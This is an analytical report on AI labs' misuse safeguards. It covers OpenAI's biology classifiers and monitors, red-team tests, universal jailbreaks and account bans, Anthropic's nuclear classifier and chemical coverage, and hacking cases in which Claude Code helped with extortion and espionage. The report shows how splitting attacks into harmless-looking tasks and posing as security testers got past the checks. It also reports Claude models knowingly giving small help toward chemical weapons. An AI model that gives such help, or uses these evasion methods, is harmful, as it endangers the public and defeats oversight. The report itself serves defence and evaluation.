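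OpenAI used the taxonomy to train the model, to sort replies in the monitor and to pick out accounts for human review. This keeps the stages consistent, but if the taxonomy omits a dangerous kind of help, all three stages may miss it.

### From request to ban

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. If a user asks the agent for detailed laboratory help on a dual-use topic, the model should answer only in general terms.

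A fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns biology but does not assess danger. Anything that concerns biology goes to a reasoning monitor, which determines where the reply belongs in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. The checks run on all of the agent's traffic at several points in each turn, covering the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final reply. The tool calls matter because an agent may search the web or run code long before it writes an answer.

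The system blocks any reply that contains help the policy prohibits. OpenAI acknowledges that a user could briefly see disallowed information before the block, either in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the display of the agent's steps, but thinks these glimpses will rarely contain enough detail to be dangerous.

Under OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a plan published the month before the agent's launch, a blocked reply also triggers an automated review and, when needed, a human one. Experts on biological threats take part in the human reviews for the agent. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat, acts against people who work through several accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

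Much of this last stage came from ordinary moderation. The agent's users are subject to the same usage policies as OpenAI's other users. The system card's general passage on enforcement, which is not about biology, also describes automated and human review, action against violators, and manual investigations that help improve automated detection. In the June plan, OpenAI ends its description of biology enforcement by referring readers to its general moderation practices.

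OpenAI had put early versions of the safeguards on o3, a reasoning model below the High threshold, and used the experience to "work out the kinks in our human review workflows". This suggests that the company adapted an existing review process to a new subject, though the same staff or software may not have handled both subjects.

The threat model, the taxonomy and the biological expertise were new. People with master's degrees or doctorates in biology helped create and validate the test data, and biology experts labelled the monitor's hardest test cases by hand. An ordinary moderator can use written guidelines to learn to recognise a scam, but probably can't tell whether a laboratory protocol contains the detail that makes it work.

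### What the test figures mean

OpenAI tested the model's training and the two automated checks separately.

| Stage | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training alone | Difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Safe reply in 0.879 of cases |
| Model training alone | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe reply in 0.969 of cases |
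| Topic classifier | A mixture representing real traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases labelled by biology experts | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

A safe reply here is either a refusal or an answer that stays general. On the same two sets of prompts, the earlier model o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate as High, scored 0.779 and 0.905. The other safeguards had to catch the remaining 12.1% and 3.1% of the agent's replies. These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty.

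The topic classifier eases the base-rate problem because it does not look for weapons at all. Conversations about biology are far more common than conversations about biological weapons, so a small classifier can find nearly all of them without burying the next stage in errors. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. If *b* is the share of traffic that concerns biology, the share that goes on to the reasoning monitor is

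*b* × recall / precision = *b* × 0.960 / 0.737 ≈ 1.3*b*.

The slower and more expensive model therefore handles only about 30% more material than the biology content itself.

Dangerous conversations are also much more common among those the reasoning monitor reviews than in the full traffic. Suppose again that ten in a million conversations are dangerous, and that 2% of the million concern biology. The topic classifier would pass on about 26,000 conversations, including nine or ten of the dangerous ones. For half of its flags to be correct, the reasoning monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,200 of the harmless conversations it receives. To meet the same standard, a single classifier that caught 90% of the dangerous conversations in the full million could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 110,000.

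The measured precision of 0.647 is not enough to tell whether the monitor meets that standard. The test cases included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor and examples near the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. About a third of the monitor's flags on these cases were wrong. It would presumably make fewer mistakes on a student's homework, but dangerous requests would also be much rarer there, which would tend to lower precision. OpenAI says it prioritized recall and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

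Multiplying the two recall figures gives 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80, so about one in five dangerous replies would get through. This figure is only illustrative because OpenAI tested the topic classifier on representative traffic with synthetic labels, and the reasoning monitor on hard cases with expert labels. The multiplication also assumes that the topic classifier misses dangerous biology as often as harmless biology. The true recall could be higher, since most dangerous requests may be easier to recognise than these test cases and the system checks each turn more than once. It could be lower against someone who studies the system and adapts.

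Estimates that combine the monitor with the model's own refusals need similar caution. On the testers' prompts, 12.1% of the model's replies were unsafe. If the monitor missed a fifth of those, about 2.4% of the prompts would produce a dangerous reply. This estimate assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently. Prompts that get past the model may well also get past the monitor, in which case the two layers would provide less protection than the estimate implies.

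A month before the launch, OpenAI's representative said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the requirement was "near perfection", and that human monitoring and enforcement had to deal quickly with any harmful use that automated detection missed. The monitor's published recall is well below that standard, so OpenAI's case depends on human monitoring and bans to deal with the misuse it misses.

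### Safety Reasoner and ordinary moderation

In October 2025 OpenAI named ChatGPT agent among the systems that use Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-reading model. The company trained this model on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the correct judgements of human experts. The experts also helped to write the policy that the monitor applies.

OpenAI's account of Safety Reasoner covers ordinary harms as well as biology. For image generation and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe material as it emerges. The two-step check for self-harm has the same design as the one for biology. The account is the clearest statement by either lab that a weapons safeguard and an ordinary one share a design, but it gives no dates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used the design first for self-harm or for biology.

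OpenAI recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, and when the quality of a judgement matters more than its speed. Biology meets the first three conditions. An agent that spends minutes on a task probably meets the fourth better than a chatbot does, because its user is already waiting.

OpenAI says it often launches a model with strict policies and spends relatively large amounts of compute applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning reached 16% of total compute, a figure that covers all its uses, not only biology. That equals about 19% of the remaining compute, which is in the same range as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Anthropic's classifiers, though the two figures measure different things.

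In October 2025, OpenAI offered the same method to anyone who moderates content by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, two models of different sizes that people can download, modify and run themselves. Developers supply their own policies and can read the models' reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the models to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. The chat service Discord was among the early testers, and OpenAI developed the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools.

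Later material makes the connection with ordinary moderation explicit. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, explains how to build the model's output into trust and safety systems. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides policies for protecting teenagers in a form the model can use directly.

OpenAI shared the method but not the biology monitor itself. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company trained the two gpt-oss-safeguard models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. The report also gives results for ordinary moderation. In an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the content correctly under all of several policies, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 43.2%. On the dataset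 that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard had nearly identical F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82.8% and 82.9%.

These results suggest that the method is at least competitive for ordinary abuse, and that OpenAI's internal version is better when it has to apply many rules at once. They can't be applied to biology. The biology monitor had an F1 of 0.730 on its own hard cases, but that score isn't directly comparable because both the material and the rules were different.

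### Testing by OpenAI and FAR.AI

OpenAI also tested how well the whole system withstood people trying to defeat it, which separate scores for each stage can't measure. It recruited 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety and gave them an early version of the agent with its safeguards. Each tester tried to meet a scoring guide that represented part of the threat model.

The testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that they considered safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that in these cases it either fixed the problem or, after manual review, found that the content was allowed. At most 16 were therefore real failures, but OpenAI has not said how many cases had each outcome.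 The 16 cases are 9% of the submissions, but this is not a failure rate, because the testers submitted only the conversations that they thought deserved attention.

In another test, participants without a background in biology answered two quizzes on producing biological agents, one on abrin and one on anthrax. Each person took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with the guarded agent available.

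| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. This suggests that the guarded agent does not help users dramatically. The published averages and margins of error imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation on the abrin quiz. The study was too small to show whether this was chance or a moderate benefit. OpenAI cites the result as evidence that users are unlikely to get far by combining harmless-looking answers over several sessions, but an hour-long quiz hardly measures that risk.

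The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all of the defences, and concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, so much of the protection could fail at once if someone compromised that monitoring. FAR.AI still preferred this to checking only the final answer, because a monitor with access to the model's reasoning can take the model's intent into account.

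### What the government testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had much deeper access. It began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, starting with o3 and an early version of the safeguards, and later tested those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company provided prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning the monitor writes before it reaches a verdict. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers.

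By the agent's launch in July, four rounds of attack and repair had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports over the whole collaboration, which continued past the release of GPT-5 in August. The repairs included product changes, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policy, and further training for the classifiers. Some problems came from the product's configuration, which let certain content avoid moderation altogether, so testing the classifiers alone would not have found them.

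According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably lose the account before finishing. This result is more favourable than a simple count of successful attacks, but it depends on account enforcement. UK AISI worked with bans switched off, so the claim that an attacker would lose the account is a prediction.

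OpenAI tested its enforcement system on two days of its testers' traffic. Every tester who was active in that time ended up in the high-risk queue for human review, and OpenAI's user operations team then reviewed the accounts by hand and banned them. Judging by its name, that team is probably a general operations group rather than a special biology unit. The test showed that the system could find people who attack it intensively. It couldn't show how many innocent users the same process would ban, because the accounts included no ordinary biologists, and it did not check whether a banned person could come back.

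The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to test the biology safeguards. The flaws that OpenAI describes CAISI finding in the agent concern the product's general security, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. These findings are evidence that outside testing can be useful, but they do not show how well the biology monitor works.

### How much the bans can do

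In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised the system on behalf of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She compared the taxonomy to a traffic light, with red for weaponization, yellow for risky dual-use material and green for general science. She welcomed OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence of danger, its detailed publication and its use of outside testers.

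The reasoning monitor checks and blocks individual replies, and OpenAI also reviews accounts. She oversimplifies when she writes that OpenAI concentrated on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a newsletter post examining labs' safety claims, is more sceptical. It argues that OpenAI's safeguards are "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company had previously argued that its models were too weak to be dangerous and now relies on protections around a model that might be dangerous. The post rates the training and the monitor as moderately robust, but says sophisticated users might be much better at evading them than the test sets implied. Since OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities its testers found, outsiders can no longer tell how hard it would be to find the next one. The post also doubts that bans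 would work, because it expects people to use several accounts.

Whether bans help depends on when the flags appear. If the checks caught 80% of dangerous replies and each result were independent, five such replies in a row would all get through only about once in 3,000 attempts. A detector that is mediocre on a single reply could be very good at identifying a person who keeps asking for weeks. But with a universal jailbreak the results aren't independent, because whatever gets one reply through will probably get the next one through too. Most of the flags would then come while the attacker was still searching for the jailbreak, as UK AISI observed. Bans can make that search slower and riskier, but they do much less against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person.

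Using several accounts weakens even this protection, because each new account starts with a clean record. OpenAI anticipated this in its threat model and has measures against it. The system card doesn't include figures on how often those measures succeed, so AI Lab Watch's objection stands, though it is based on expectation rather than testing.

The two reviews agree more than their tone suggests. Teran also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect malicious users. AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI's work about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's.

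To find jailbreaks after launch, OpenAI invites selected researchers to look for a single strategy that works on a series of biological questions, and it watches social media and its own traffic. A response team confirms each jailbreak, repairs the automated checks and updates the policy or the tests if necessary.

### The design in 2026

OpenAI still used the same basic structure when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a topic classifier that selects content for a reasoning model "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", which places the content in a taxonomy and blocks high-risk replies. The structure now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. OpenAI has also added topic classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The reasoning model reviews content if any of the topic classifiers flags it. This should raise recall but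 also increase the amount of material to review.

OpenAI now trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts, although it does not report how much their failures still overlap. Its tests of the monitor now also include conversations that its technical investigations team wants the system to catch, so enforcement work helps to evaluate the monitor.

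OpenAI's account enforcement has become more graduated. An account that reaches a set level of biological risk can receive a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. Short of a suspension or ban, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, limit its access to advanced biology or invite the user to apply for trusted access. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk cases, so a user's record can now change what the model will answer. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where so much work is dual-use.

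The model's own refusals have improved on OpenAI's tests, with a small loss for harmless questions.

| Biology prompts, model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe reply | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe reply | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless: no needless refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The gap was much larger on a fixed set of severe biological jailbreaks, where Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. Most of that gap is probably due to the choice of prompts, because attacker models had written them specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models.

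SecureBio tested the guarded system with its own questions and found a similar trade-off. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Not all of the answers to the remaining 17.1% are dangerous, because SecureBio drew its own line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and it noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that a model's replies vary considerably in risk.

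GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, use the safeguards it built for GPT-5.6 rather than the Astra safeguards.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it was still building a programme for biologists whom the blocks would hinder. It now runs a form of that programme, called Trusted Access for Biology Research, and checks an organisation's credentials and intended use before loosening the limits on dual-use help. OpenAI continues its monitoring and still blocks the highest-risk requests.

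## Anthropic's nuclear classifier and the coverage of chemical weapons

Governments keep much nuclear weapons expertise secret, so a lab can't obtain it as easily as OpenAI could recruit biologists to help write its biology policy and judge the hardest cases. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories.

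Secrecy is less of an obstacle for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, and Anthropic had already tested its Constitutional Classifiers on chemical questions. But its public statements are clearer about its nuclear classifier than about when, or whether, its blocking classifiers began to cover chemical weapons.

### From secret knowledge to a classifier

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means attacking a model to see whether it gives away dangerous information. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which presumably let them ask questions they could not have typed into an ordinary account.

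After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier that can flag conversations in real time.

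Checking the classifier was harder than building it because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could simply share its real examples. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of similar ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

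Anthropic had also used synthetic examples for its biological classifiers, but it wrote the rules for those itself, with advice from experts. For the nuclear classifier, a government agency supplied the criteria and checked the results.

### What 300 prompts can show

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, then corrected the story.

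The three figures also reveal how many of the prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test set,

0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

In a set of 300, that means about 220 harmful prompts and about 80 harmless ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful prompts. It flagged none of the harmless ones, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would not flag legitimate discussions. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

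If ten of every 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were about developing a weapon, a classifier with that error rate would catch nine or ten of them and might wrongly flag up to 37 of the others. As few as one in five of its flags would then be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single error.

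The classifier may also catch fewer harmful requests in practice than its detection rate suggests. Anthropic derived the test prompts from the agency's examples, refined the classifier over several rounds, and does not mention holding back a separate set of prompts for a final test. According to Axios, the company used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Anthropic called the testing preliminary and described the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, whereas an attacker would try to make a harmful request look harmless.

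### What happens after a flag

When Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier, the classifier was already running on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to the company's safeguards. The announcement describes monitoring and does not mention blocking replies. In an overview nine days earlier, Anthropic had written that it could block a response entirely only in a narrow set of cases. Unlike a flag from the biological classifiers, a nuclear flag therefore most likely leads to a further check without blocking the reply. The partial coverage also suggests this, since a user could get around a block on only some conversations by asking again.

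Anthropic already had a tool for the further check, called hierarchical summarization, which summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find account-level problems. The company used it to monitor Claude's computer use and possible cyber misuse, because some abuse, such as an automated influence campaign, is visible only across many interactions.

Anthropic used the same tool to review conversations flagged by its nuclear classifier. Events in the Middle East had led users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic could see that these were harmless when it reviewed several flagged conversations together. OpenAI's design for biology similarly follows a broad first check with a second one, but OpenAI's second check can block the reply, while Anthropic's comes after the conversation.

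Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic but published no detection rate or number of false positives. Its one specific example of a success is that the classifier correctly flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The test is more credible for being blind, but it gives little indication of how the classifier would handle someone who hides their purpose.

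The announcement also leaves out what happens to an account after the summaries confirm a suspicion. The general rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* presumably apply. They allow the Safeguards team to warn users or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

### Reviewing what few people may see

Reviewers can usually look at the prohibited material when they check for abuse such as scams or images of child abuse. The hardest question about a nuclear conversation may be whether Claude's answer matches classified information, which in the United States only people with the right security clearance may see. Government experts have that clearance, but Anthropic can't freely show them its users' conversations.

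A reviewer at Anthropic can therefore judge only whether a conversation fits the indicators. If the agency had to leave a telling sign off the list because it was too sensitive to share, both the classifier and the reviewer could miss it, and neither the reviewer nor anyone reading an appeal would have a way to discover the mistake. OpenAI's biology taxonomy can have gaps too, but outside biologists can find them by testing the system.

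The closest precedent in ordinary moderation is hash matching, which lets a lab recognise illegal images without keeping them. The NNSA's indicators similarly let Anthropic use knowledge it does not hold, but someone has to interpret them and apply them to new conversations.

Other labs could reuse the approach without repeating the year of secret testing. Anthropic planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

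### When did chemical coverage begin?

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025 did not cover chemical weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, later explained that biological weapons had been the company's major initial focus because of their potential consequences. False positives were probably another reason, since the chemical classifiers in the research tests had made many mistakes on advanced questions. Chemistry also comes up in cooking, cleaning, farming and many kinds of industrial work, so mistakes would affect a wide range of users.

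Until Anthropic extended the classifiers, it relied on Claude's refusals and on ordinary detection and enforcement to guard against chemical misuse. But in tests that let Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operate a computer, both models sometimes knowingly helped efforts to develop chemical weapons in small ways, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A classifier that checks only for biological weapons would not be designed to catch such help.

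The later evidence that Anthropic's classifiers blocked chemical weapons content is indirect. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the ASL-3 standard mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons and that it had developed input and output classifiers to meet that standard. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic also treated the two as a single category of threat. This suggests that the classifiers had come to cover chemical weapons, but neither document gives a date for the change.

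Other descriptions are narrower. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on bug bounties it had run between April and September, and called their target "our biological weapons classifiers". The bounties used eight questions and covered three generations of deployed classifiers. Anthropic could still have a separate chemical classifier, or a broader system that kept an old name. But the published results are evidence about biology, and no comparable results show how well Anthropic blocks chemical requests.

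Coverage also depends on which conversations a classifier checks. After Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the biological classifiers had not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.

### xAI and OpenAI on chemistry

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had filters for both biology and chemistry by August 2025, according to its model card for Grok 4. They are topic filters, so in principle they select requests by subject, whereas Anthropic's constitution separates harmful from harmless uses of the same subject.

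A topic filter is easier to build because it doesn't have to judge how much an answer would help an attacker. Without that judgment, its effect on legitimate users depends heavily on how narrowly the lab defines the topic. A filter that blocked everything about chemistry would catch nearly every dangerous request, but it would also block students' ordinary questions. OpenAI's topic classifiers avoid this problem because they only select material for its reasoning monitor. The GPT-6 Astra system card explicitly includes chemistry in that arrangement, and it is more definite about chemical blocking than Anthropic's public descriptions of its own classifiers.

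### What the usage policy changed

Anthropic's written rules prohibited chemical weapons long before its classifiers could have covered them. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned the design, marketing, distribution and use of weapons, explosives and dangerous materials, without naming CBRN weapons. It listed the ban under illegal and highly regulated goods and services, along with gambling.

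Anthropic announced a revised usage policy on 15 August 2025, to take effect a month later. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) summarised changes on cybersecurity, political content and law enforcement but not the new wording on weapons. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* identified that wording by comparing the old and new texts. The new clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, prohibits developing high-yield explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including their precursors and modifications that help them evade detection.

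| Policy | What the weapons rules name |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Weapons, explosives and dangerous materials in general |
| September 2025 | Also high-yield explosives, CBRN weapons and their precursors |
| Current version | Also improvised explosive devices, plans to deploy CBRN weapons, changes that make biological or chemical agents more harmful, and software for operating weapons |

The 2025 revision probably changed little about what users could do, since the old ban on weapons and explosives already covered the worst cases. It did bring the public rules closer to Anthropic's internal risk assessments, which already grouped high-yield explosives with CBRN weapons. The ASL-3 capability threshold, however, covers only CBRN weapons. The clearer rule gives reviewers a firmer basis for closing an account, but it doesn't by itself create a classifier for explosives.

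Anthropic also tells users in its current policy that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. The company may adjust the safeguards for approved users, and it names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for chemistry or nuclear engineering.

### Specialists and conventional weapons

In March 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* reported that Anthropic was recruiting a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. Anthropic told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, that the job was like others it had created in sensitive areas.

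Anthropic's job advertisement *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) largely describes the work of a moderation team. The manager reviews traffic for violations, responds to escalated cases, and helps engineers refine detection systems and automated enforcement tools. The listed qualifications, which are less usual for a moderator, are a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. The advertisement shows that Anthropic wanted human experts to review chemical cases, but it does not show that the company had a chemical classifier that blocks replies. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Threat Intelligence Manager, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives and Advanced Weapons*, is for a single post investigating misuse across all these subjects.

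By September 2026, Anthropic was also blocking requests about conventional weapons. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the Safeguards team introduced new classifiers to detect and block weapons development after it found people misusing Claude for that purpose. Building a detector after finding abuse is the older pattern of moderation, whereas Anthropic had built its biological classifiers before it could establish that its models were dangerous enough to need them. The company expects the new classifiers to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual-use.

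## Anthropic's account investigations of hackers using Claude

Anthropic found the misuse that led it to build its conventional weapons classifiers by investigating accounts, as it had already done with hackers. Its Threat Intelligence team investigates the most serious abuse and shares its findings with the people who build detectors. Two of the team's cases in 2025 involved Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes software and can run commands on a computer. In one, a criminal stole data and demanded ransoms. In the other, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state spied on companies and government agencies. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases, as it does with spammers, but the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

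### The extortion campaign

According to Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, one person used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected 17 or more organisations in one month. The organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped at every stage, from finding weak points and breaking in to sorting the stolen data, setting the ransom and writing the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

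Anthropic's analysts found the attacker through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they searched for suspicious activity instead of waiting for a routine alert. The company did not explain what they noticed first. It banned the accounts associated with the operation and began developing a classifier for this type of activity. It also worked on a second detection method so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour, which suggests that the standard process had missed this case.

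Anthropic sent "key partners" technical indicators, which are traces that other companies can use to recognise an attacker. In its announcement of the report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the company said it had also shared them with the relevant authorities. Anthropic did not publish how long the investigation took, but it later dated the discovery to June 2025, about two months before the report.

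### GTG-1002

The second case began in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity on the attackers' accounts triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002, from the company's internal numbering of "generative threat groups". The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

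People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in between. The extortionist had directed Claude much more closely.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Banning an account immediately limits the damage but warns the operator, while waiting may reveal more linked accounts but exposes victims to further harm. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data it gathered.

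| | Extortion campaign | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | A manual search by analysts | Sustained activity that triggered detection |
| Length of investigation | Not published | Ten days |
| Targets | Possibly 17 or more organisations in a month | About 30, with a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Bans | The associated accounts | Accounts as Anthropic identified them |
| Who received information | Key partners and authorities | Authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, affected organisations |
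| New detection | A tailored classifier and a second method for routine enforcement | Better cyber classifiers and prototypes for early detection of autonomous attacks |

### Why single messages looked harmless

GTG-1002 built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The extortionist similarly wrote a file of standing instructions that described the work as security testing under official support contracts.

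It is hard to disprove such a story from a message alone. Companies hire specialists to attack their systems, and these specialists use many of the same tools as criminals. GTG-1002 itself relied mostly on standard, openly available testing software. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack, and the conversation usually doesn't show that. Anthropic's biological classifiers could block certain answers based on their content, but a classifier for hacking may receive identical requests from a criminal and a contractor.

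Some messages in the extortion case were far less ambiguous. No security test requires a ransom note or a plan for selling stolen records, so a good classifier could have caught those requests individually. Gaps in classifier coverage were therefore probably part of the reason Anthropic did not catch the case automatically. But even a perfect detector of ransom notes would have flagged the attacker only after the data was stolen.

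A later case shows more directly how dividing the work helps an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian developer of surveillance malware who made ten openly malicious requests, nine of which Claude refused. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work across smaller sessions.

Counting flags across a whole account can help distinguish attackers from genuine testers. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of a tester's requests and 4% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but over 1,000 requests the tester would collect about 20 flags and the attacker about 40. If the flags are independent, chance would seldom move the tester's total by more than nine, so the two accounts would be easy to tell apart.

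This only works if the attacker's messages look at least slightly more suspicious than the tester's. If they look the same, both accounts collect flags at the same rate, however many requests the classifier sees. A monitor could still detect that one supposed tester was working on thirty unrelated organisations, but only if it tracked what the requests were about.

### Hierarchical summarization

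Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use the example of a click farm in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or cheating its advertisers, and only the pattern over many requests reveals which. A conventional classifier turns each interaction into a number and discards the details that would show the pattern.

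Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization, the method it later applied to nuclear flags, to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. It has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. The user's prompt and Claude's reply can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. The summary takes a few hundred tokens and covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world and details such as the languages used.
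2. The model combines these summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. Hundreds of them fit into one pass. The report lists the types of use, analyses the possible harms and cites typical interactions.
3. The model assigns the pattern to a harm tier, using written definitions and examples of each tier. It can also do this for single interactions. The tier determines which cases go to human reviewers.
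4. A reviewer reads the report. If it appears to describe a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team can then warn or ban the user.

Members of the Safeguards team tested the first step by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from real users and Anthropic's own testers. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present, and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor flaws.

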